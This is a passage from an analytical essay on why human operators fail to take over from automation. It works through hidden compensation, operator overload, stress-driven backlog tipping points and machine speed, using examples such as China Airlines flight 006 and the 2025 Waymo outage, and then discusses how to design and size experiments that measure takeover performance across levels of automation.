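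If the disturbance grows at a rate g, the machine's limit is M and the person's limit is H, the trouble stays hidden for M/g and the time available is (H − M)/g. A stronger machine therefore leaves less time for a takeover. The table assumes that people need a median of 2 minutes, with the spread of 0.5 used for drivers in the time calculation:

| Machine's limit | Hidden for | Time available | Failed takeovers |
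|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 10 min | 15 min | under 0.01% |
| 15 units | 15 min | 10 min | 0.06% |
| 20 units | 20 min | 5 min | 3% |
| 22 units | 22 min | 3 min | 21% |
| 24 units | 24 min | 1 min | 92% |

Raising the machine's limit from 10 to 15 units makes almost no difference to the chance of failure, while raising it from 20 to 24 makes failure nearly certain. The stronger machine may still be the better choice, because it handles more disturbances without help. For example, a machine with a limit of 20 units can handle a disturbance that stops growing at 18. A designer can also keep the strength and remove most of the danger by displaying how hard the machine is working. An alarm at 10 units would give the person 15 minutes, whatever the machine's limit.

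On 19 February 1985, China Airlines flight 006, a Boeing 747SP, was cruising at 41,000 feet towards Los Angeles when its outer right engine lost power. The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) shows that the crew knew the engine had lost power, but the captain did not notice how much the autopilot was correcting to keep the wings level. Kaber and Endsley probably meant this flight when they cited a 747 as an example of an autopilot hiding an engine failure, which differs from the NTSB's account.

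A pilot would counter the missing thrust mainly with the rudder. The autopilot could use only the roll controls on the wings, up to the equivalent of turning the control wheel about 23 degrees. As the aeroplane slowed, it needed more and more of that range:

| Time | Control wheel | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | about 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the limit | about 3° left |
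| 10:13:58 | at the limit | level |
| 10:14:33 | about 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left, autopilot disconnected | 64° right |

The control wheel turned in front of the captain, but his hands were not on it and he did not normally check it when scanning his instruments. He was watching the airspeed fall. He disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster, and within about four seconds the wheel returned to the centre, which removed the autopilot's correction. The aeroplane rolled onto its back and fell more than 30,000 feet. The captain regained control after it came out of the clouds, and stabilised it at about 9,500 feet. Two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured.

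The accident closely fits the first half of the model. The bank angle hardly changed while the autopilot's effort tripled, and the roll began within seconds of the autopilot reaching its limit. The NTSB concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control.

The model explains less of what happened next. In the worked example people fail because the disturbance outgrows their strength, but according to Boeing's training manual, the rudder could balance a failed outer engine. The captain also had 67 seconds after the autopilot reached its limit before he disconnected it. He did not know how far the aeroplane had banked, he had not applied any rudder, and he then became disoriented in cloud. At one point the control wheel went 59 degrees to the right, the direction in which the aeroplane was already rolling. The same engine had lost power at high altitude on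 two earlier flights, and both crews had restarted it lower down and continued.

Boeing's manual told pilots to trim the rudder until the control wheel was roughly centred before disconnecting the autopilot. Had the captain done this, the wheel's position would have shown him how much the autopilot was correcting, and the aeroplane would have stayed nearly level when he took over.

### Overload

One operator who supports several machines can fall behind even if every request is easy. Suppose requests arrive at a rate λ and the operator can handle them at a rate μ. If L requests are unfinished on average, a new one has to wait for those L and then for its own turn, so its total time is W = (L + 1)/μ. During that time λW new requests arrive, and in a steady state this equals L. Substituting λW for L gives

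W = 1/(μ − λ)

This standard queueing formula assumes that requests arrive independently at random and that handling times vary widely around their average. It also gives the share of requests that take longer than a deadline t, which is e^(−(μ − λ)t). For an operator who can handle 30 requests an hour:

| Requests per hour | Average total time | Over 10 minutes | Over 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
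| 15 | 4 min | 8% | under 0.01% |
| 25 | 12 min | 43% | 0.7% |
| 27 | 20 min | 61% | 5% |
| 29 | 60 min | 85% | 37% |

At 30 requests an hour, the queue keeps growing. If each vehicle in a fleet asks for help once every two hours, expanding the fleet from 54 vehicles to 58 raises the number of requests from 27 to 29 an hour and triples the average response time.

Whether this amounts to a tipping point depends on the deadline. If requests must be finished within an hour, failures stay rare until the operator is very busy, then climb steeply. If the deadline is ten minutes, the operator already misses it 8 per cent of the time at half capacity, and failures climb more steadily as the load grows. A manager who watches only the average time would see the same sharp bend in both cases.

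The table assumes a steady flow of requests, but many dangerous overloads are surges. If requests jumped to 60 an hour for one hour, about 30 would still be waiting at the end of it. If the rate then fell back to 15 an hour, the operator would need another two hours to clear the backlog.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had a surge of this kind on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm first. The worker makes that one decision, and the car still does the driving. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and their requests came in a concentrated spike. The backlog delayed some responses and added to the congestion. Waymo paused its service and directed the cars to pull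 over.

That sequence matches the model. The same checks had worked in smaller outages, as they would in a system with spare capacity. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that Waymo had been unable to deal with so many cars needing help at once and should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. But Waymo did not publish the number of requests or staff, or the length of the delays, so outsiders cannot calculate how close to capacity it normally runs.

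Lost communications could also explain some of the stalled cars. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, and a car that cannot reach a remote worker has to wait even if the queue is short. Waymo's account mentions only the backlog. Its records could distinguish lost contact from an overload by showing whether the cars' requests ever arrived.

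Waymo's main remedy is to give the cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. If this works, it lowers λ, which could help more during a surge than a few extra staff. The outage also exposed a weakness in relying on a minimal-risk state. A single stopped car is usually safe, but many can block a street. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. Each stalled car could then make the next one slower to clear, an effect the queue formula leaves out because it keeps μ constant.

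### Backlog and stress

Rudolph and Repenning (2002), in *Disaster Dynamics*, modelled people whose working speed depends on how much is waiting. They considered interruptions, meaning unexpected events that stop a task or plan, and only those that people already know how to handle. If n interruptions are pending and people want to clear them within a time T, they need to work at a rate n/T. Rudolph and Repenning defined stress as this rate divided by the normal working rate R₀, so

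dn/dt = λ − R₀ · f(stress)

where λ is the rate at which interruptions arrive and f is the effect of stress on performance. A little stress makes people work faster, and too much makes them work more slowly because they lose track of tasks and make mistakes.

An invented curve makes the consequences easy to calculate. Suppose that with n interruptions pending, up to 40, a person resolves n − n²/40 of them a minute. The rate peaks at 10 a minute when 20 are pending, then falls to zero at 40. The backlog holds steady when the person resolves interruptions as fast as they arrive, which happens at

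n = 20 ± √(400 − 40λ)

With 7.5 arrivals a minute, the two solutions are 10 and 30. To see what happens near each one, let x be a small departure from it. Then

dx/dt ≈ (n/20 − 1) · x

At n = 10 the bracket is −0.5, so a small disturbance halves about every 1.4 minutes. At n = 30 it is +0.5, so a small disturbance doubles in the same time. The unstable balance at 30 is the tipping point. A backlog of 29 gradually falls back towards 10, while a backlog of 31 grows until work stops completely after about four minutes.

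| Arrivals per minute | Usual backlog | Tipping point | Time for a small disturbance to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 4 | 36 | 0.9 min |
| 7.5 | 10 | 30 | 1.4 min |
| 9.1 | 14 | 26 | 2.3 min |
| 9.9 | 18 | 22 | 6.9 min |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | never |

At 3.6 arrivals a minute, the person could absorb more than 30 extra interruptions at once. At 9.9, the person would still be keeping up with the work, but five extra interruptions at once would be too many.

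This differs from an ordinary queue, which clears once arrivals fall below capacity. With 35 interruptions pending, the person in the example resolves only 4.4 a minute, so returning to the usual 7.5 arrivals a minute would not clear the backlog. Someone would have to cut arrivals below 4.4 a minute or remove part of the backlog.

Rudolph and Repenning found the same behaviour in simulations. The system recovered when they increased arrivals by 100 per cent for one minute, but collapsed when they increased them by 120 per cent. In two simulations with the same average arrivals, the steadier system survived, while the one with twice the variation collapsed after about an hour. They also ran 1,000 simulations at each of 12 levels of variation. Even at the lowest level, systems survived for between 78 and 15,000 minutes, so a long record without trouble would not prove that a system was safe.

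Rudolph and Repenning applied the model to the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner on 3 July 1988 and killed 290 people. The crew had seven minutes to decide what to do about an approaching aircraft while fighting gunboats with their forward gun jammed and listening to several radio channels, sometimes with a different message in each ear. The model gives a plausible reason why one more demand could have ruined their judgement, but nobody measured the crew's backlog or how fast they were clearing it. Rudolph and Repenning also built the model from case studies of disasters, so its resemblance to such disasters is weak evidence for it.

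The curve is disputed. It comes from the Yerkes-Dodson law, which began with experiments that gave mice electric shocks, and critics doubt that the result applies in other settings. Rudolph and Repenning reply that the evidence is better for urgent tasks, especially when performance means the rate of correct responses. Their tipping point doesn't depend on the curve's exact shape, but it does require performance to fall as the backlog grows. If performance only levelled off, the system would behave like an ordinary queue.

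Flight 447 only partly fits the model, because the crew never recognised the stall and the model does not cover problems for which people have no ready response.

The model supports fixed rules for shedding work. Rudolph and Repenning describe a night on an aircraft carrier when several aircraft with mechanical trouble were waiting to land. The crew sent the worst affected to an airfield ashore, and it ran out of fuel on the way. Its two pilots ejected safely and the other aircraft landed. Stopping to rethink a procedure at such a moment can be dangerous because the backlog grows in the meantime.

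### Machine speed

People can also lose the ability to step in because machines become faster, even if the people have not changed. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) described an abrupt transition in stock trading to an "all-machine phase" with many extreme price movements that each lasted less than a second. An earlier version of their work covered 18,520 events between 2006 and 2011.

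An event counted as one of these mini flash crashes if the price moved at least ten times in the same direction, by more than 0.8 per cent in total, within 1.5 seconds. On 7 October 2008, for example, shares in Goldman Sachs fell 1.6 per cent in less than 400 milliseconds and then immediately recovered.

Johnson's explanation, in the University of Miami press release *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), is that trading algorithms start to adopt the same behaviour and form crowds. To illustrate the effect, if 100 algorithms each buy or sell one share at random, their orders mostly cancel and the typical imbalance is about 10 shares. If they act in four crowds of 25, it is about 50, and if they all act together it is 100, ten times larger with the same number of traders.

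Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, blamed market rules instead. They examined 5,140 of the events, from four volatile months, and attributed 68 per cent to intermarket sweep orders. Such an order lets a trader buy or sell immediately on one exchange without searching the others for a better price. The trader must still match the best price displayed on each of the other exchanges, but the rules do not protect the offers behind it. A large order can therefore use up all the offers on one exchange while better ones remain elsewhere. They attributed another 5 per cent to exchanges automatically passing orders on, and 28 per cent fitted neither category.

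This is good evidence of how most of the crashes happened, but weaker evidence of why so many orders arrived at that moment. Several algorithms acting alike could have used sweep orders, but a single large order could have produced the same pattern, so the crowding explanation needs evidence about who sent the orders.

*Mini-Flash Crashes, Model Risk, and Optimal Execution* (2017) lists further explanations for these crashes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission attributed most of them to human error, including poor risk management. Other researchers blamed a shortage of standing offers to buy and sell, which may have contributed to 38 per cent of the crashes from 2006 to 2011. If either explanation is right, the crashes are weaker evidence for an abrupt change in how machines interact.

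Whatever caused the crashes, exchanges can let people take over by slowing trading down. Golub and colleagues explain that when a share's price moved far enough, the New York Stock Exchange suspended automatic trading in it for between a fraction of a second and a minute or two. In the longer pauses, a designated trader had time to step in and find or supply more offers.

### Early warning signs

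Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. In the backlog example, a disturbance takes 0.9 minutes to halve at 3.6 arrivals a minute, but 6.9 minutes at 9.9 arrivals a minute. Random fluctuations also grow because each one lasts longer and overlaps with the next. If the arrivals remain equally irregular, the standard deviation of the backlog is proportional to 1/√k, where k is the recovery rate, so the standard deviation is about 2.8 times as large at the higher arrival rate.

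These signs are useful only if the system approaches its tipping point slowly. A sudden batch of work can push a healthy system past that point without any earlier change in its fluctuations, and a power cut can overload remote staff in the same way. Hidden compensation can make the readings that people normally watch misleading. On flight 006, the bank angle stayed steady until the autopilot ran out of control authority, and the only warning was in the control wheel. A sub-second market crash is over before anyone could respond to an alarm.

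Slow recovery is also hard to measure near the tipping point, where it matters most. Successive readings are more alike there, so each adds less information. In the example, an hour of data is equivalent to about 30 independent readings of the variance at 7.5 arrivals a minute, but only about six at 9.9.

Rudolph and Repenning suggested a different warning sign, which they had not tested. As the backlog grows, people at first resolve more interruptions. If they begin to resolve fewer while the backlog is still growing, they have passed their peak. With 7.5 arrivals a minute in the worked example, this change comes at a backlog of 20, well before the tipping point at 30. With 9.9 arrivals a minute, the tipping point is at 22, and there would be almost no time to use the warning.

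False alarms are a serious problem for any of these signs. Fluctuations can grow because the work has become more irregular, and recovery can slow because a less experienced colleague has started a shift. Suppose one hour in 1,000 leads to a collapse, and a monitor detects 90 per cent of those hours but also sounds an alarm in 5 per cent of safe hours. Fewer than one alarm in 50 would be real.

Each false alarm also interrupts someone who may already be interrupted too often. A warning is therefore safer if it triggers a minor automatic response, such as sending new requests to another operator, than if it sends a message that someone has to read and judge. A warning that triggers a disruptive response, such as stopping a whole fleet, needs a much lower rate of false alarms.

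### Identifying the mechanism

All four mechanisms can look the same in an accident record, with a long quiet period followed by a sudden failure. Simulator tests can tell them apart:

| Mechanism | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden compensation | Let a disturbance grow slowly, and show the machine's effort to only half of the operators | The operators who can see the effort succeed much more often |
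| Overload | Send a surge of requests, then return to the usual rate | Response times recover without further help |
| Backlog and stress | Send surges of increasing size, returning to the usual rate after each | Beyond a certain size, the backlog keeps growing after the surge has ended |
| Machine speed | Tell the operators exactly what will happen, then run the failure at full speed and again slowly | Even the prepared operators fail at full speed but succeed when it is slower |

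The surge tests need separate results for each operator, since averages can hide sharp individual limits.

A system can also have more than one of these mechanisms, and fixing one may leave the others in place. On flight 006, an alarm showing the autopilot's effort would have alerted the captain to the growing imbalance, but it would not have helped him once he was disoriented in cloud. If stalled robotaxis block one another, extra remote staff can answer requests sooner, but they still have to free the cars in a workable order.

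## Running an experiment across levels of automation

Service records rarely contain enough takeovers to give a failure rate for each level of automation, so designers usually have to cause failures deliberately in a simulator. The experiment has six steps:

1. Choose levels that differ by one function. If one pump warns of falling blood pressure and another also recommends an infusion rate, a difference in takeovers points to the recommendation. If the other pump also changed the rate itself, nobody could tell which function did the harm.
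2. Train everyone to do the whole task by hand, and check that they can. Otherwise a failed takeover may only mean that the person never learned the task.
3. Assign people to levels at random, and let the automation work without a fault until they rely on it.
4. Make it fail at a moment they cannot predict, in the same situation at every level.
5. Record whether each person noticed, how long they took, whether they responded correctly, and whether the process reached the safe condition before the deadline. Count anyone who never responds as a failure.
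6. Put another group through the same events entirely by hand. If 6 per cent of nurses lose control of a patient's blood pressure after the pump fails, and 5 per cent of nurses who had been setting the rate themselves also lose control, the automation explains little of the risk.

### An air traffic control experiment

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, carried out most of these steps with 204 students in Australia. The students watched a simulated map of airspace, usually with about eight aircraft, and had to prevent conflicts, in which two aircraft would pass within five nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically of each other.

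All the students first judged 560 pairs of aircraft without help, then had 25 minutes of training and managed traffic by hand for half an hour. Half the students then received a lower degree of automation, which highlighted every pair at the same altitude on converging paths. They had to work out whether each highlighted pair would come too close and, if so, intervene. The other half received a higher degree, which resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft up 1,000 feet.

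Over the next three half-hour scenarios, the automation handled 24 of 30 conflicts correctly and did not respond to the other six, which were the same for both groups. An alarm sounded only if the aircraft actually came too close.

Students with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer on average to resolve the conflicts that the automation had missed. The effect size, d, was 0.46, so the difference was a little under half the standard deviation between students. In a random pair with one student from each group, the student with more automation would be slower about 63 per cent of the time. The published statistics give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 5 to 19 seconds for the average difference.

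The two groups did not differ significantly in the share of missed conflicts they resolved (p = 0.14). However, this result is consistent with a difference of up to about half a standard deviation, as large as the difference in response time. The response times cover only the conflicts that students resolved, so failing to notice a conflict does not count as a slow response.

The experiment cannot show which function caused the delay, because the lower degree of automation only helped with analysis, while the higher one also chose the action and carried it out. No group worked by hand during the three scenarios, so the experiment also cannot show whether the highlighting itself slowed people down, or by how much.

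### Workload, fatigue and trust

Every three minutes, the simulation paused and the students rated their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement with the task on a scale of 1 to 10. Griffiths and colleagues wanted to know whether these ratings could predict a poor takeover, because a system that detected a struggling operator could change the automation or reschedule work before anything failed.

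Students were less likely to resolve a missed conflict if they had just reported more workload or fatigue than usual. Each extra point of workload divided the odds of success by 1.75, and each extra point of fatigue divided them by 1.40. A student who normally resolved 90 per cent of missed conflicts would resolve about 84 per cent after a one-point rise in workload. Each extra point of trust multiplied the odds by 1.36. Students who were more tired than the others also did slightly worse. None of the four ratings predicted speed when the researchers analysed both groups together.

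The same team had found different results in 2022, using the same higher degree of automation with 102 students. Students responded more slowly as their trust rose, and among those who already trusted the automation most, each extra point of trust added almost ten seconds. Extra fatigue made the least tired students faster, and workload made no difference. In the 2025 group with the same automation, workload predicted takeovers, but trust and fatigue did not.

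Griffiths and colleagues point out that the 2025 students reported more fatigue and a higher workload, which might explain some of this. Chance could too, because four ratings, two outcomes and three comparisons for each make 24 tests, and about one in 20 tests is significant when there is no real effect. A hospital should not yet let a pump change its level of automation based on a nurse's report of feeling tired.

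### Finding out what people knew

The students' ratings measure how they felt, but not whether they understood the traffic. The best-known test of such understanding is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), in which the experimenter freezes the task at random times, blanks the screens and questions people, as Kaber and Endsley did. Clark and colleagues (2017) and Sethumadhavan (2009) found that people's situation awareness correlated with how long they took to take over.

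SAGAT tests what people can recall, so it gives no credit to an operator who has forgotten a value but knows where to look. Freezing the task also interrupts the work, and operators can learn from the questions what to watch. A variant called the Situation Present Assessment Method leaves the displays visible, but answering still takes attention from the task. Griffiths and colleagues did not measure situation awareness, partly to avoid more interruptions.

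Eye tracking can measure operators' attention without interrupting them. Researchers at Halden, a Norwegian centre for nuclear simulator studies, scored how much attention operators paid to the displays that mattered in each scenario. In two studies, these scores correlated with answers to freeze-probe questions at about 0.5 in magnitude, so the two measures shared only about a quarter of their variation. An operator can look at a gauge without taking in what it means. The researchers did the scoring by hand and found it too laborious to be practical.

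Heart and brain recordings can reveal effort that people do not report. Watkins, Grasso and colleagues (2022), in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, compared two neighbouring levels of automation in simulated nuclear emergency procedures. At the lower level, the machine needed the operator's consent before acting, and at the higher level it acted unless the operator objected. Effects of the level and the type of task showed up in the recordings but sometimes not in the operators' ratings. The higher level did not consistently reduce workload, and in some scenarios it increased the time pressure operators felt.

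An operator's heart may beat faster from concentrating well or from being lost. To tell which, an experimenter could record eye and heart measures during the takeover itself and ask the SAGAT questions of a separate group, stopped at the same point, so that the questions do not alert anyone who still has to deal with the failure.

### One surprise per person

A participant can be surprised by a failure only once. Merlo and colleagues (2000) found that people detected failures better after the first one. In the air traffic experiment, students met six failures in 90 minutes, so for most of that time they knew the automation could miss a conflict.

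Making the failures realistically rare would take far longer. The students dealt with 20 conflicts an hour, so if the automation had missed only one in 1,000, a student would have waited 50 hours on average for a single failure.

An experimenter can instead let the automation work perfectly for most of a session and then make it fail once near the end. This gives one useful result per person. Repeated failures give many more, but people may learn the response by heart. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* describes a way to reduce this problem in a driving simulator. The researchers widely varied how soon the car would leave the road if the driver did nothing, so that drivers could not practise for a few familiar cases.

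Drivers who have experienced several failures expect another, even when the failures vary. Repeated failures are therefore useful for measuring how well an alert driver steers to safety, but they will overstate the chance that an unsuspecting driver notices a failure. An experiment can collect both kinds of evidence by giving every driver one unexpected failure and then a series of varied ones, and reporting results from the first failure separately from the rest.

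### How many takeovers to test

Suppose a level of automation has a true failure rate of p. The chance that n independent takeovers all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent, the experimenter needs enough successes that a system with a 1 per cent rate would produce them no more than 5 per cent of the time:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

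The experiment therefore needs 299 takeovers without a failure. Smaller experiments rule out much less:

| Takeovers, all successful | Failure rates ruled out |
|---|---|
| 8 | above 31% |
| 20 | above 14% |
| 59 | above 5% |
| 100 | above 3% |
| 299 | above 1% |

The nuclear simulator study of procedure automation used eight crews. With so few, every crew could succeed by chance at a level of automation where more than a quarter of takeovers fail.

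If one takeover fails, the number of trials needed to show a failure rate below 1 per cent rises to 473. With two failures, it rises to 628. The experimenter has to choose the number of trials beforehand, because anyone who keeps adding trials until the result looks good will eventually approve some unsafe systems.

A system that is safe enough can also fail the test. If its true failure rate is 0.5 per cent, half the limit, it has only a 22 per cent chance of 299 successes in a row. A test of 628 takeovers that allows two failures would pass the same system about 39 per cent of the time. Even that is low for a system this safe, so planning for only the minimum number of takeovers is seldom sensible.

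These calculations assume that takeovers are independent, but takeovers by the same person are not, because someone who fails once is more likely to fail again. If each person performs m takeovers and ρ is the correlation between results from the same person, the equivalent number of independent takeovers is the total number of takeovers divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

In the air traffic experiment, about 37 per cent of the variation in accuracy came from differences between students. If ρ is 0.37, 612 takeovers, six by each of 102 students, give about as much information as 215 independent ones. This figure is rough because the statistical model behind the 37 per cent measures variation on a different scale from the raw successes.

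Testing surprise failures at four levels, with a limit of 1 per cent, would therefore take about 1,200 nurses, and few hospitals could recruit that many. A hospital could instead accept a 5 per cent limit for the nurses and add an independent safeguard against the remaining failures. It could also time a smaller group and estimate the failure rate by fitting a curve to their times, but the estimate would depend on an assumption about the slowest nurses.

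### Locating the unsafe level

Suppose a hospital does recruit 1,200 nurses and divides them equally between four pumps, each of which automates one more function than the one before. Each nurse faces one unexpected failure. The results below are invented. The upper bound is the highest failure rate consistent with the result at 95 per cent confidence, and the last two columns give the number of failures that two simple models would predict:

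| What the pump does | Failures in 300 | Rate | Upper bound | Slope model | Step model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displays the pressure | 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Also warns of a fall | 4 | 1.3% | 3.0% | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| Also recommends a rate | 22 | 7.3% | 10.3% | 14.5 | 23.5 |
| Also sets the rate | 25 | 8.3% | 11.4% | 28.9 | 23.5 |

The unsafe level is the lowest one whose upper confidence bound exceeds the limit. With a limit of 5 per cent, that is the pump that recommends a rate. With a limit of 1 per cent, even the pump that only displays the pressure has an upper bound above the limit, although its observed rate is exactly 1 per cent. In that case, 300 nurses were too few to show that the display is safe, but the experiment has not shown that it is dangerous. Showing that a level is unsafe requires its lower confidence bound to be above the limit as well.

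The tester should start with the lowest level and stop at the first one that fails. This keeps the chance of approving any unsafe level at or below 5 per cent, however many levels there are. The tester can approve an unsafe level only if the lowest unsafe level passes, which has at most a 5 per cent chance of happening.

The hospital may also want to know whether failures increase steadily or jump. In the slope model, the logarithm of the odds of failure rises by the same amount from each pump to the next. In the step model, the first two pumps share one failure rate and the last two share a higher one. The following statistic measures how far each model is from the results:

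G² = 2 Σ O ln(O/E)

where O is an observed number and E the number that the model predicts, and the sum covers both the failures and the successes for every pump. G² is 5.8 for the slope and 0.4 for the step, so the step fits better.

The step had an advantage, though, because the hospital could put the break wherever it fitted best. A standard correction, the Akaike information criterion, adds 2 for each quantity estimated from the results. The slope has two, its starting point and its steepness, so its score rises to 9.8. The step has three, the two rates and the position of the break, so its score rises to 6.4. Lower scores are better, so the step still comes out ahead, but the margin is modest for an experiment with 1,200 people. Testing a new group on only the warning pump and the recommending pump would be a better check than reanalysing the same results.

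The slope model also treats the four pumps as equally far apart, which is unjustified because degrees of automation are only ranks. If someone treated the step from a warning to a recommendation as much larger than the other two, the same results could lie on a smooth line. The experiment can show which change in function goes with a large rise in failures, but it cannot place a threshold at "level 2.5", because no such pump exists. A hospital that wanted something in between would have to build and test it, perhaps as a pump that shows its recommendation only after the nurse has entered a rate.

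Numerical quantities such as available time do not have this problem. If a threshold lies between 6 and 10 seconds, an experimenter can look for it by testing 8 seconds.

Averaging results across operators can hide sharp individual limits. Finding one operator's limit requires testing that person at several levels of automation, and they will expect the later failures. This method can therefore find individual limits only for operators who expect a failure.

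### Whether the failures are realistic

In the air traffic experiment, the automation missed a conflict for no reason that a student could discover. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson criticised experimenters for relying almost entirely on "elementary" failures like this one, in which a single function stops or makes an error while everything else keeps working.

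They distinguished elementary failures from systemic ones, in which the automation may be working as designed but has false sensor data or faces conditions it was not built for. They also described breakdowns in the interaction between people and machines, such as a machine entering a mode without the operator knowing. In the systemic failures of Flight 72 and the 737 MAX accidents, the automation kept running on false readings, so the pilots had to realise it was wrong and then stop it. Participants do not have to do either in a test where the automation simply switches off.

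Fifteen published commentaries responded, and none defended the usual failures as realistic. In one, Kanaan and Donmez examined driving research and found only two studies that used systemic failures. They noted that many of the others tested similar takeover scenarios.

The commentators disagreed about what to do instead. van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, proposed a complementary classification, but shared Skraaning and Jamieson's view that operators regard any loss of the automation's support as a failure. Mumaw, in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), thought specialists in human performance should focus on how the display shows what the automation is doing. His argument covers accidents in which the automation worked as designed. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that researchers should understand how automation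 fails before deciding how to correct it.

In *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, Cooke wanted to study failures across whole systems of several people and machines. Skraaning and Jamieson sympathised but said that such failures were hard to stage even in a realistic simulator. In *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, Chiou (2024) questioned whether the field needed a single classification and saw benefits in using several definitions. She also worried that people might use the terms to blame operators.

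The most important objection for someone designing an experiment is that nobody has yet shown that people respond differently to the different classes of failure. If they respond the same way, the simpler tests are good enough. Skraaning and Jamieson accept that this evidence is missing and are running simulator experiments on systemic failures at Halden. In the meantime, a hospital could take its test failures from its own incident reports and include at least one in which the pump keeps operating based on a false pressure reading.

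Experimenters usually scatter a fixed number of failures at random, so participants can learn how often the automation fails but not when to expect it. Experienced operators often know which conditions cause trouble, such as patient movement that makes a sensor misread. A laboratory test that removes these clues could make skilled operators look less prepared than they are.

### Predicting takeovers with a model

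Because experiments are expensive, a designer might prefer to calculate how operators would respond. *Implementing Lumberjacks and Black Swans Into Model-Based Tools to Support Human–Automation Interaction* (Sebok and Wickens, 2017) describes three software tools for this. One assesses the flight management systems that pilots use to plan and follow a route. Another predicts how people supervise a robotic arm like the one on the International Space Station. The third predicts how astronauts would handle automation failures during long missions.

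All three tools model whether someone will notice an unexpected signal. The predicted time is shorter if the signal is conspicuous or expected, and longer if the operator is busy or looking elsewhere. The tool for long missions also accounts for the degree of automation, its reliability, and whether it fails by giving wrong advice or none.

To check the robotic arm model, researchers trained 36 people to move a simulated arm by hand, with a recommended path on the screen, or under automatic control. As automation increased, routine performance improved, but people became worse at detecting and managing failures. The model's predictions for the three conditions correlated with the results at 0.97.

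The test of the long-mission tool handled the surprise problem well. Participants monitored a cabin's air supply while working with the robotic arm. At the end, without warning, the program that normally diagnosed faults and recommended repairs did not appear. Across four conditions, predicted and measured times correlated at 0.99 for detecting the fault and 0.88 for repairing it.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look because each is based on only three or four conditions. With three conditions, two unrelated sets of numbers would have a correlation of at least 0.97, positive or negative, about 16 per cent of the time. With four, the chance is 12 per cent for a correlation of at least 0.88 but only 1 per cent for one of at least 0.99, so the detection result is the strongest of the three. A high correlation also does not mean that the predicted times are right. A model that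 predicted twice the observed time in every condition would correlate perfectly with the results but be dangerously wrong about a ten-second deadline.

The comparisons used average times, while the failure rate depends on the slowest people. The models can produce a spread of times when run repeatedly, but matching the averages well does not show that the spread is correct.

The models also cannot show whether more automation makes takeovers worse, because Sebok and Wickens assumed that it does when they built them. If Jamieson and Skraaning are right that levels of automation are a poor guide in complex workplaces, a model based on those levels will have the same error in its predictions.

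A model is still useful for deciding what to test. A designer with ten possible pump displays could discard those on which the model predicts nurses would miss the warning, then test the remaining two or three on the limited number of unsuspecting nurses available.

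## Repeating the measurement as human skill declines

Suppose an infusion pump passes its test with one failed takeover in 100, and the nurses in the test had spent years setting infusion rates by hand. If 15 per cent of nurses leave each year and their replacements have only ever worked with the pump, the original nurses make up 52 per cent of the staff after four years. If the newcomers fail in 10 per cent of takeovers, the ward's failure rate has risen from 1 to about 5.3 per cent, although the pump is the same and no nurse has become worse at taking over.

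The experienced nurses may also lose skill, since they no longer practise. If the hospital has cut the extra staff that manual work requires, or thrown away the paper charts, even a skilled nurse may be unable to take over. The hospital therefore has to repeat its test, more often if people lose the skill quickly.

### Hand-flying and thinking in airline pilots

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, about three quarters of those hours in aircraft with a flight management computer, which navigates along a planned route.

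The 16 pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact. Only two still practised, even occasionally, with both the autopilot and the display that tells pilots how to steer turned off. Yet when the pilots flew towards the airport without either aid, they strayed from their course in only one of 48 assignments. They missed 15 per cent of their assigned speeds by more than 10 knots, compared with 8 per cent on autopilot, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

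The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight management computer. Only one completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away from an abandoned landing without an error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Nearly all of them could still operate the beacon equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next.

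The researchers also blocked the airspeed probes, as ice probably had on flight 447. All 16 pilots noticed a problem and 15 diagnosed it, but 15 also followed the false reading until the stall warning went off. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first warning, which the pilot of flight 447 did not do. Even so, half the pilots triggered the warning at least four times, and one 13 times.

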